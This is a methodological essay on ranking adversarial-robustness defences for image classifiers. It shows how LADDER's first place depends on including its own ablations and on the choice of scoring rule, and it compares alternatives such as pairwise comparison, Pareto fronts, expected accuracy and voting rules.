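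The case for average rank is stronger in LADDER's black-box tests, where the attacker sends no queries and so cannot see which attack works. Goodfellow accepts that some black-box attackers cannot try several attacks and keep the best. But they can still try the attacks on several surrogate models and use the examples that fool the most of those models. If the attacker's choice is unrelated to the model's weaknesses, the average over attacks is a sensible guide to expected performance. Even then, the number of errors depends on the model's accuracy, which its rank does not show.

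## Can the choice of rivals or of scoring rule change the winner?

LADDER's first place on SVHN depends on two models that nobody would release. LADDER_cavRandom and LADDER_Random are ablations, the usual name for such altered versions of a method. Removing them from the pool (the set of methods ranked against one another) and ranking the other seven models again gives this table:

| Model | Clean | FGSM | JSMA | PGD | CW | Song | AutoAttack | Average rank | Published |
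|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-trained | 5 | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 21/6 = 3.50 | 3.83 |
| PGD-trained | 7 | 1 | 1 | – | 5 | 6 | 1 | 21/6 = 3.50 | 4.17 |
| CW-trained | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 | 3 | 22/6 = 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Song-trained | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | – | 6 | 22/6 = 3.67 | 4.00 |
| LADDER | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 26/7 = 3.71 | 3.71 |
| Undefended | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 26/7 = 3.71 | 4.00 |
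| FGSM-trained | 6 | – | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 23/6 = 3.83 | 4.83 |

No accuracy has changed, but LADDER drops from first to joint fifth, level with the undefended model.

A model's rank in a column is 1 plus the number of models that beat it there. Adding a model k to the pool therefore raises model j's average rank by

(number of columns in which k beats j) / nⱼ,

where nⱼ is the number of columns in which j has a result. LADDER beats both ablations in all seven columns, so they add nothing to its average. The rivals are less fortunate. Both ablations beat the FGSM-trained model on clean images, under CW and under Song and colleagues' attack. That costs it six places over six columns, so its average rises by exactly 1. The PGD-trained and CW-trained models lose four places each, and the JSMA-trained, Song-trained and undefended models lose two each.

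The winner of the published ranking depends on just one of these places. Under Song and colleagues' attack, LADDER_cavRandom scored 98.72% and the JSMA-trained model 98.69%. If LADDER_cavRandom had scored 0.04 percentage points lower, the JSMA-trained model would have had an average rank of 3.67 in the full pool of nine and finished ahead of LADDER.

The rankings on the other datasets change too. The next table leaves out all of LADDER's variants, including LADDER-GAN, and keeps Zhou and colleagues' rule for ties. The last two columns show each model's place averaged over the four datasets, as in the earlier comparison, first with the reduced pool and then with the published one.

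| Model | SVHN | MNIST | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Mean place, no variants | Mean place, published pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-trained | 3.67 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 2.13 | 3.38 |
| JSMA-trained | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.83 | 2.00 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| LADDER | 3.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 3.57 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Song-trained | 3.67 | 4.33 | 2.50 | 6.33 | 4.13 | 4.38 |
| Undefended | 3.71 | 2.86 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.50 | 3.63 |
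| PGD-trained | 3.50 | 5.33 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.63 | 5.50 |
| FGSM-trained | 3.83 | 4.83 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 6.50 | 6.50 |

LADDER no longer comes first on any dataset, and its clear lead across datasets turns into third place.

This doesn't prove that the CW-trained model is the better defence, because the new ranking depends on its pool as much as the old ranking did. On SVHN, LADDER is still more accurate than the JSMA-trained model in four of the six columns they share. But the smaller pool is easier to justify because it contains one version of each method, whereas the published pool contains three or four versions of LADDER on three of the datasets. Zhou and colleagues had a good reason to test the ablations, and nothing suggests that they included them to improve LADDER's rank.

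### Test columns as voters

Average rank is a form of the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. If test columns are the voters and k models are the candidates, a model with rank r in a column earns k − r points. In a table without gaps, the model with the best average rank therefore has the most Borda points.

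The Borda count violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how the voters order those two. In the SVHN example, a change of about 0.04 points in LADDER_cavRandom's accuracy would reverse the order of LADDER and the JSMA-trained model, even though their own results would stay the same.

Comparing the models two at a time avoids this problem. One model beats another if it is more accurate in most columns, and no third model can affect that. But the results may go round in a circle, as they do in LADDER's own SVHN grid. LADDER, the JSMA-trained model and the Song-trained model all have results in five columns:

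| Columns | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, CW | Song-trained | LADDER | JSMA-trained |
| FGSM, PGD | JSMA-trained | Song-trained | LADDER |
| AutoAttack | LADDER | JSMA-trained | Song-trained |

LADDER beats the JSMA-trained model in three of the five columns, the JSMA-trained model beats the Song-trained one in three, and the Song-trained model beats LADDER in four. Whichever model a provider picks, one of the other two does better in most columns. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

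The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method based on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions, which no rule can meet together when there are at least three candidates and two voters:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of the voters' rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
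- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as above.

Average rank on a complete table meets the first four conditions, so it must fail the fifth. Pairwise majority fails the second. The eight rank-based procedures in Vote'n'Rank, a framework for combining benchmark results, must each fail at least one.

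### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. Mean accuracy also uses the size of each difference, so the theorem does not apply to it. A third model cannot change which of two models has the higher mean, but the columns with the widest spread of scores have the most influence on the ordering.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of candidates and covers only changes in voters' preferences, so it does not directly cover the removal of a model. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) restates it for lists of models that can grow or shrink, and reaches the same conclusion.

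The theorem also doesn't show how often trouble occurs. It requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, and real results may be more orderly. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models that had answered exam questions in 57 subjects. It ranked small sets of models by measures such as accuracy and speed, then combined the rankings by pairwise majority. The result was a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, while one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency gave one in 80.84% of cases. Attacks that expose different weaknesses probably resemble this last group, since one model's strength may be another's weakness.

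Some theorists reject the independence condition. In *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Maskin calls it unjustifiably strict because it prevents a voting rule from reflecting how strongly voters feel. A voter who ranks five candidates between x and y probably cares more about the choice between x and y than one who ranks x and y next to each other. Maskin finds that the Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies a weaker condition together with some other requirements.

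This argument suits elections better than tables of accuracies. A ballot doesn't directly measure how strongly a voter feels, so the number of candidates ranked between two others is useful evidence. A tester already knows the size of each difference in accuracy. On SVHN, both ablations rank between LADDER and the FGSM-trained model under CW, but LADDER's developers included them for another purpose, so their presence is not evidence that the 3.35-point gap matters more.

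### How easily other rankings change

Reversals are easy to find in other benchmarks. In one example, Gordienko and colleagues compare 15 language models on world history questions by their average rank for accuracy, speed and output length. Adding Llama-2, which is less accurate than all of them, moves Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 is faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude-3-Opus drops in the speed ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

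Zhang and Hardt studied the worst case in eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate. For each benchmark, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for additions that would change the order of this group the most. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model moved by at least half the greatest possible distance. In a test of how attractive computer-generated pictures look, 40% of the pairs of models changed order.

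These changes are less dramatic than they sound. The picture benchmark has only 26 models, so its top fifth is about five models, and half the greatest distance is two places. The search also looked for the most disruptive additions, which an ordinary study would rarely include by chance. But the search was approximate, so it may have missed even larger changes.

Zhang and Hardt's main finding is that benchmarks whose tasks disagree more about the order of the models are also less stable. For the eleven benchmarks, the correlation was 0.61 or 0.50, depending on how they measured movement. They also studied seven benchmarks that use mean scores. Extra models cannot affect those, so they replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on a task but should not change their order. The correlation was stronger, at 0.96 or 0.77, but the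 search could make a substantial change, randomising up to about 99% of a task's answers.

The average ranks of the seven models in the SVHN grid run only from 3.50 to 3.83. If the models ranked in the same order in all seven columns, the averages would run from 1 to about 6.3 (not 7, because five of the columns have only six results). The order varies so much between attacks that the averages barely separate the models, and almost any change can reorder them. More similar attacks would make the ranking steadier, but a provider who fears unknown attacks needs the variety.

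### Significance tests that depend on the pool

Significance tests based on average ranks don't reliably catch such fragile differences, because their results also depend on which rivals are included. Benavoli and colleagues give an example with two algorithms, A and B, that each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin. When only these two are compared, they show no difference. When three more algorithms are added, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which exceeds the test's threshold of about 1.4 for a significant difference.

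Adding rivals can also hide a real difference. In a simulation where B is better than A, a test of these two alone detects the difference 94% of the time. Adding three much stronger algorithms leaves the gap between A and B unchanged but multiplies the threshold for detecting it by √5, so the detection rate falls to 4.6%.

Benavoli and colleagues also describe almost exactly LADDER's situation, in which a researcher compares a new method and k weaker variants of it with an existing method B. When B wins on a dataset, the new method ranks one place below it, but when the new method wins, its variants take the next places and B ranks k + 1 places below. B therefore has to win on k + 1 times as many datasets as the new method to match its average rank. With two variants, B has to win on three-quarters of the datasets. LADDER's advantage was smaller because its ablations often ranked below the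 rivals as well.

Real classifiers show the same instability. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple classifier, with a more elaborate version on 54 datasets, adding two of five other classifiers to the pool each time. The difference between the two versions was significant in seven of the ten possible pools. They recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, such as the sign test, which counts wins, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also considers which wins are larger. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equivalent) of 0.0002, whatever else is in the pool.

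Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, found that this does not solve the whole problem, because the threshold for significance can still depend on how many methods are compared. Researchers who run many tests usually make the threshold stricter, so that luck alone is unlikely to produce a significant result. Under the common Holm correction, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, which is 0.0083 for four methods (six pairs) and 0.0014 for nine methods (36 pairs).

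Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues measured this effect by comparing four classifiers for time series, such as sensor readings, alongside every possible set of four others from a list of 19. Across the 3,876 sets, they found four different patterns of significant differences among the original four classifiers. In another test, they simulated weaker versions of two methods, DrCIF and TS-CHIEF. Replacing the weak TS-CHIEF with a weak DrCIF moved the real DrCIF ahead of the real TS-CHIEF and made the difference between them significant.

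They would therefore drop the correction, while Benavoli and colleagues insist on keeping it. Without it, 36 comparisons between equally good methods would produce about two false alarms on average. But a researcher who applies it can make an unwelcome difference insignificant by adding methods. Choosing beforehand which pairs to compare fixes the number of tests, which removes most of the conflict.

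The choice hardly matters for LADDER's SVHN grid, because no defence could pass either test with six planned comparisons. Passing would take a p-value of 0.0083 or lower, but a model that beat a rival in all six columns they shared would get 2/2⁶, or about 0.031, which is the lowest either test can give.

### Changing the scoring rule

Testers also choose the datasets, the measure of performance and the way of combining results. Nießl and colleagues examined how much these choices matter by reanalysing a study of 13 methods that predict cancer patients' survival, run on 18 datasets. They varied four things:

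- the datasets, using all 18 or one of eight subsets, such as those with few patients;
- the measure, which judged either the predicted probabilities or only the order of patients by risk;
- the treatment of missing results, in four ways;
- the summary, which was the mean, the median, the average rank or the number of first places.

This gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others came second at best. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, came third at best. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

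A researcher acting in good faith would not try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated one who favours a single method and changes one choice at a time, keeping each change that improves the method's rank. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed at most two changes. The choice of measure and datasets generally affected rank most, and the treatment of missing results affected it least. Some of the spread in ranks is noise because the subsets had only eight to ten datasets, but a reader who sees a single published ranking cannot tell how much of that ranking is noise.

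The winner on SVHN also changes with the rule:

| Rule | First place |
|---|---|
| Average rank, nine models | LADDER (3.71) |
| Average rank, seven models | JSMA-trained and PGD-trained (3.50) |
| Average rank, seven models, close relatives of the training attack also withheld | JSMA-trained (2.83) |
| Median rank, nine models | PGD-trained (3) |
| Most first places, nine models | PGD-trained (3) |
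| Mean accuracy, each pair compared on shared columns | PGD-trained |

The PGD-trained model does well partly because FGSM and AutoAttack resemble the attack it trained on, so its three wins are not clear evidence that it is the better defence. LADDER comes first only under the published scoring rule.

### Limiting the effect of these choices

Testers should fix the pool of methods and the scoring rule before they see any results. The pool should contain methods that somebody might use, with one version of each, chosen on validation data. Fixing the pool in advance stops researchers from choosing the one that favours their method, but it does not ensure that the pool is the right one.

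Ablations belong in a separate table because they test whether part of a method helps, and comparing them directly with the full method is enough to show this. LADDER beats both of its ablations in every SVHN column, but that is irrelevant to whether it beats the JSMA-trained model.

Testers can also leave out each model in turn, recalculate the ranking, and report whether the winner changes. The Python package *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024) measures how sensitive a benchmark is to irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models.

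Pairwise comparisons make the result for two methods independent of the rest of the pool. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a grid with a cell for each pair, containing the mean difference in accuracy, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. They order the methods by mean accuracy, which also doesn't depend on the pool if every method has all its results. Without the p-values, LADDER's row for SVHN would be:

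| Compared with | Columns LADDER wins | Columns LADDER loses | Mean difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained | 3 | 3 | −0.1 |
| JSMA-trained | 4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| PGD-trained | 3 | 3 | −2.8 |
| CW-trained | 3 | 3 | +0.3 |
| Song-trained | 2 | 4 | +0.8 |
| Undefended | 3 | 4 | +1.3 |

LADDER wins most columns against only one of the six rivals, but that rival has the higher mean accuracy. The Song-trained and undefended models each win most columns against LADDER but have lower mean accuracy. The grid shows these conflicts, but a provider who must release one model still has to decide whether frequent small wins matter more than a few large ones.

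Publishing the raw table lets readers make that decision themselves. Zhou and colleagues printed the accuracy behind every rank, so a reader can remove the ablations and recalculate the average ranks in a few minutes. Nobody could have discovered from the average ranks alone that LADDER's first place on SVHN depended on the ablations.

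## What can be reported instead of an average rank, or beside it?

The raw table leaves every decision to the reader, but a provider who has to release one model needs a shorter summary. The alternatives to average rank differ mainly in whether they keep clean and robust accuracy separate and in the assumptions they require about the attacker.

### Keeping clean and robust accuracy apart

RobustBench lists clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in separate columns. A third column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any outside test. The leaderboard also flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. It marks models trained with extra data, because Croce and colleagues consider such data a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy.

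RobustBench averages accuracy only when no attacker is involved. For ordinary image damage such as noise or blur, it averages over all types and severities. Under AutoAttack, it counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks. Croce and colleagues criticise an older benchmark, DEEPSEC, partly for using average instead of worst-case performance over several attacks.

A scatter plot shows the two accuracies together, with one point per model. The best candidates form the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model matches or beats on both measures. The table does this for LADDER's CIFAR-10 grid, using AutoAttack to measure robustness. The table's mean and harmonic mean each combine the two accuracies into one score.

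| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | On the front | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.99 | 42.31 | yes | 65.7 | 57.4 |
| JSMA-trained | 87.87 | 67.63 | yes | 77.8 | 76.4 |
| LADDER | 85.92 | 47.75 | no | 66.8 | 61.4 |
| LADDER-GAN | 85.04 | 45.68 | no | 65.4 | 59.4 |
| CW-trained | 84.53 | 77.55 | yes | 81.0 | 80.9 |
| PGD-trained | 79.12 | 69.37 | no | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| FGSM-trained | 67.21 | 63.08 | no | 65.1 | 65.1 |
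| Song-trained | 48.66 | 10.75 | no | 29.7 | 17.6 |

The JSMA-trained model beats LADDER on both measures, and the CW-trained model beats the PGD-trained one on both, so a Pareto front removes LADDER and the PGD-trained model. A Pareto front needs no weights, but it does not choose among the remaining models, and it removes fewer as the number of measures grows. With all seven SVHN columns, it removes only LADDER's two ablations.

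How informative the plot is depends on which attack is on its axis. Zhou and colleagues plot clean accuracy on CelebA against accuracy under Song and colleagues' attack. LADDER appears in the favourable top right corner, but the undefended model scores higher under that attack, 92.05% against 87.10%. With PGD on the axis instead, the Pareto front consists of LADDER and the CW-trained model, which is better evidence for LADDER.

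A robustness curve plots A(ε), the share of images that a model classifies correctly when the attacker has a budget of ε. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes it as showing how performance gradually declines under stronger attacks. In the earlier comparison on CIFAR-10, for example, the L-infinity-trained network with variation regularisation was less accurate on clean images than the one without it, but more accurate at 8/255 and 12/255. Their curves cross at a budget below 8/255, so which network is better depends on the budget.

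Dai and colleagues try to express the steepness of such declines as one number, the stability constant:

L = max |acc(f, P₁) − acc(f, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|.

Here acc(f, P) is the accuracy of model f under attack P, P₁ is an attack known to the trainer, and P₂ is any other attack of similar difficulty. The difficulty s is the error rate of a network trained directly on that attack. A small L means accuracy changes little between similar attacks. But L is harder to interpret than a curve. If two attacks are almost equally difficult, the denominator is close to zero and L can become enormous. On the leaderboard it ranges from 1.75 to several thousand. The model with 1.75 was trained on only 0.55% of the attacks, which left few pairs to compare.

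### Single scores for clean and robust accuracy

Worst-case accuracy assumes that the attacker will use whichever attack works best:

W(f) = min over attacks a of acc(f, a).

Reporting each model's lowest accuracy across the attacks suits a provider who fears a determined attacker, but one faulty test can decide the result. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues' attack gives the lowest accuracy for every model except the one trained on it. The others score between 23.92% and 31.27%, and LADDER-GAN comes first. If the attack's generated pictures are poor, these scores partly measure picture quality. Without that attack, the CW-trained model comes first with 76.90%, and LADDER has 47.75%.

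The mean of clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R is (C + R)/2. It lets a gain in one make up for an equal loss in the other. The harmonic mean is

H = 2CR/(C + R).

*On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy because it reflects a very low value better than the ordinary mean does, and adds a weight for users who care more about one accuracy than the other. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) uses the harmonic mean for a similar reason, to lower the score of models that gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness. The undefended model on RobustBench, with 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy, has an ordinary mean of 47.4% but a harmonic mean of 0.

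If M is the ordinary mean, the formula can be rewritten as

H = M − (C − R)²/(4M),

so the score falls with the square of the gap between the two accuracies. This explains why the FGSM-trained model comes seventh by mean on CIFAR-10 but fourth by harmonic mean, ahead of LADDER. Its two accuracies are only 4.13 points apart, whereas LADDER's are 38.17 points apart. Yet the FGSM-trained model would classify more inputs correctly than LADDER only if attackers altered more than 55% of them. A provider has no obvious reason to want equal accuracies for their own sake.

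The arithmetic and harmonic means of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack often agree on which model is better. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports both means for ReBAT, an adversarial training method, with and without a larger budget in the later part of training. The larger budget raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 50.91% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%. The arithmetic mean fell from 66.4% to 64.2%, and the harmonic mean from 62.7% to 61.5%.

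MultiRobustBench's competitiveness ratio corrects for the difficulty of each attack. For a model f and a set of attacks P, it is

CR(f) = 100 × average over P of acc(f, P)/acc*(P),

where acc* is the best achievable accuracy under that attack. Dai and colleagues estimate it by training ResNet-18 networks directly on the attack and averaging three runs. Replacing the average with the minimum gives a worst-case version. Adding a rival does not change a model's score, and a large lead counts for more than a small one.

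But the ratio depends on the reference networks. If a reference network trained on an attack reaches only 20% accuracy, a model that guesses at random among ten classes gets 10% accuracy and a ratio of 50%. The average version of the ratio also needs a weight for each attack, which should match how often attackers use it. The results withheld from LADDER's grid could supply the reference values without counting towards any rival's score.

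### Expected accuracy when some inputs are attacked

If attackers alter a share p of the inputs, chosen at random, a model's expected accuracy is

E(p) = (1 − p)C + pR.

The ordinary mean is the special case p = 0.5. For LADDER and the PGD-trained model on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the two expected accuracies are equal when

85.92(1 − p) + 47.75p = 79.12(1 − p) + 69.37p.

This gives p = 6.80/28.42, or about 0.24. If attackers alter a tenth of the inputs, LADDER's accuracy is 82.1% and the PGD-trained model's is 78.1%. If they alter half, LADDER's accuracy falls to 66.8% and the PGD-trained model's to 74.2%. The earlier threshold of 0.42 for the same two models was calculated from their average accuracy under five attacks, so the threshold depends heavily on the choice of attack.

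Neither model is on the Pareto front, so neither is the best choice at any p. Among all eight models, the undefended one has the highest expected accuracy when p is below about 0.04, the JSMA-trained one when p is between about 0.04 and 0.25, and the CW-trained one above that. On SVHN, LADDER is on the front but has the highest expected accuracy only when p is between about 0.24 and 0.26.

The formula treats every error as equally harmful. If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold between LADDER and the PGD-trained model becomes

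p = 6.80/(6.80 + 21.62k).

For k = 10 it is only 0.03. A provider whose customers could lose a lot from a successful attack should therefore prefer the PGD-trained model to the other one, even if attacks are rare.

A fixed p is a poor assumption when attackers choose their inputs. An attacker who can test images beforehand, for example on another copy of the model, will send only those that fool it. Suppose that images the model gets wrong anyway stay wrong when altered. Each chosen image then turns a right answer into a wrong one, and expected accuracy becomes

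C − p, for p up to C − R,

after which no vulnerable images are left and accuracy stays at R. With a tenth of the inputs altered, LADDER's accuracy is now 75.9% instead of 82.1%. The PGD-trained model overtakes it at p ≈ 0.17 instead of 0.24.

The share p may also depend on the model. Under the same assumption, AutoAttack fools LADDER on 44% and the PGD-trained model on 12% of the images each would otherwise classify correctly. Attackers have more to gain from attacking LADDER, so they may do it more often. A provider can still calculate E(p) for a range of values of p, but should treat it as a forecast for careless attackers and use worst-case accuracy for determined ones.

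### Combining results from several datasets

Painsky proposes estimating the probability that a model will come first on a new dataset. The obvious estimate is its share of first places so far, but second and third places also contain information. His estimate for model j is

p̂ⱼ = (w₁n₁ⱼ + w₂n₂ⱼ + …)/n,

where nₖⱼ is the number of datasets on which the model came k-th, n is the total number of datasets, and the weights add up to 1. A cautious version uses only the first two places, with w₁ = 1 − 1/(2n + 2). This choice minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error. A second version finds the weights by leaving out one dataset at a time and predicting its winner from the others.

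On TabZilla, a benchmark of difficult tabular datasets, the programs CatBoost and XGBoost won equally often, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost only five. The second version therefore gave XGBoost a win probability of 0.278 and CatBoost 0.245. When Painsky tested this version on held-out datasets, its average prediction loss was 1.78, compared with 1.86 for counting wins and 1.91 for the Borda count. On two other benchmarks, it improved on counting wins by only 0.02 and 0.03.

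The method assumes that datasets are independent and that the new one comes from the same distribution as the old ones. This may be reasonable for datasets, but an attacker does not draw attacks at random from the tester's list. The estimates also still depend on which models are in the pool. With four datasets, the cautious version sets w₁ to 0.9. If models are placed by published average rank and tied places are split equally, LADDER's estimated win probability is 0.46, but it falls to 0.04 when LADDER's variants are removed from the pool. Painsky advises leaving out algorithms that are not serious contenders.

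Standardised scores keep the size of each difference. *ScoringBench* converts a model's result s on a dataset to

z = (s − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' results there, and then averages z over the datasets. It is useful when datasets have different scales. But μ and σ also depend on the pool. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the gap between LADDER and the PGD-trained model is 1.1 standard deviations. If the Song-trained model, with its accuracy of 10.75%, leaves the pool, the same gap becomes 1.7. *ScoringBench* recommends publishing a summary based on ranks and one that reflects magnitude.

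Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, offer eight voting rules for different aims. In the table, r is a model's rank on a task and k is the number of models:

| Rule | Winner | Suitable aim |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Finding specialists |
| Borda | Most points, with k − r per task | Counting every place equally |
| Dowdall | Most points, with 1/r per task | Giving top places more weight |
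| Threshold | Fewest last places | Avoiding poor results |
| Baldwin | Last one left after repeatedly removing the model with the fewest Borda points | Finding a model that beats each rival |
| Condorcet | Beats every other model on most tasks | The same, but there may be no winner |
| Copeland | Largest value of models beaten minus models lost to | The same, when no model beats all the others |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | Avoiding a heavy loss to any one rival |

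The Copeland rule suits LADDER's grid, where some cells are withheld, because it compares two models only on the columns they share. On SVHN without the ablations, the JSMA-trained model beats four of the six other models and loses to one, for a score of +3. The PGD-trained model scores +2 and LADDER −1. With the ablations included, these scores become +5, +4 and +1, so the JSMA-trained model has the highest score either way.

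Rofin and colleagues also search for task weights that would make a given system the Condorcet winner. On SVHN, no weights would let LADDER beat every rival. It beats the undefended model only under FGSM, JSMA and AutoAttack, the same three attacks under which it loses to the PGD-trained model. Putting enough weight on these attacks for LADDER to beat the undefended model therefore makes it lose to the PGD-trained model.

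A Copeland ranking still depends somewhat on which systems are in the pool. Rofin and colleagues started with two systems from GLUE, a set of language tasks, and added the others one at a time. The order of the first two changed 2.8 times on average under Copeland and 8.0 times under Borda, but Copeland produced more ties.

The broadest comparison of these methods comes from recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Shevchenko, Zholobov and colleagues (2024), in *From Variability to Stability*, ran 11 algorithms on 30 datasets and combined the results in eight ways. EASE ranked first under all eight, but lower places varied more. For example, SLIM came fourth by average rank but tenth by harmonic mean, which a few results near zero can lower sharply.

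They also tested how well two rankings agree when each uses only five randomly chosen datasets:

| Method | Correlation, 5 datasets | Correlation, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.834 | 0.899 |
| Average rank | 0.825 | 0.912 |
| Copeland | 0.816 | 0.907 |
| Performance profile | 0.799 | 0.895 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.717 | 0.825 |
| Minimax | 0.525 | 0.767 |

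Average rank did well here, which supports using it when the pool of algorithms is fixed. But it failed the tests in which Shevchenko and colleagues removed algorithms or added near-copies of existing ones. Copeland's method failed only the near-copy test, while the geometric mean and the performance profile passed both.

A performance profile gives the share of datasets on which a model's score, multiplied by a chosen factor β, would equal or exceed the best score. At β = 1, this is the share on which the model has the best score. Larger values also count near misses, so the profile distinguishes narrow defeats from heavy ones. If we treat LADDER's CIFAR-10 columns as datasets and set β = 1.2, the CW-trained model is within that factor of the best score in all six of its columns, the PGD-trained model in five of six and LADDER in three of seven.

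### A reporting template

To choose a defence, a provider can first set a minimum accuracy for clean images and for each attack, and discard the models that fall short. They can then discard any model that another one matches or beats on both clean and worst-case accuracy. They can compare the rest by expected accuracy over a plausible range of p, giving more weight to worst-case accuracy if attackers can test their examples beforehand. An average rank can appear beside these figures if the report names the pool.

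The template below lists what the provider needs for each candidate, filled in for LADDER on CIFAR-10:

| Item to report | LADDER on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | No parameters and no queries to the model |
| Surrogate models | Not named |
| Network and training examples | ResNet18, with 50,000 generated pictures |
| Clean accuracy, with the undefended model's | 85.92% (88.99%) |
| Accuracy under each attack | FGSM 58.26%, JSMA 75.84%, PGD 60.18%, CW 53.92%, Song 29.85%, AutoAttack 47.75% |
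| Share of images that withstand every attack | Not reported |
| Accuracy at several attack strengths | Not reported; FGSM and PGD at 0.3 only |
| Variation between training runs | Not reported |
| Expected accuracy under AutoAttack | 82.1% at p = 0.1, 66.8% at p = 0.5 |
| Average rank and pool | 4.00 among eight models, including LADDER-GAN |
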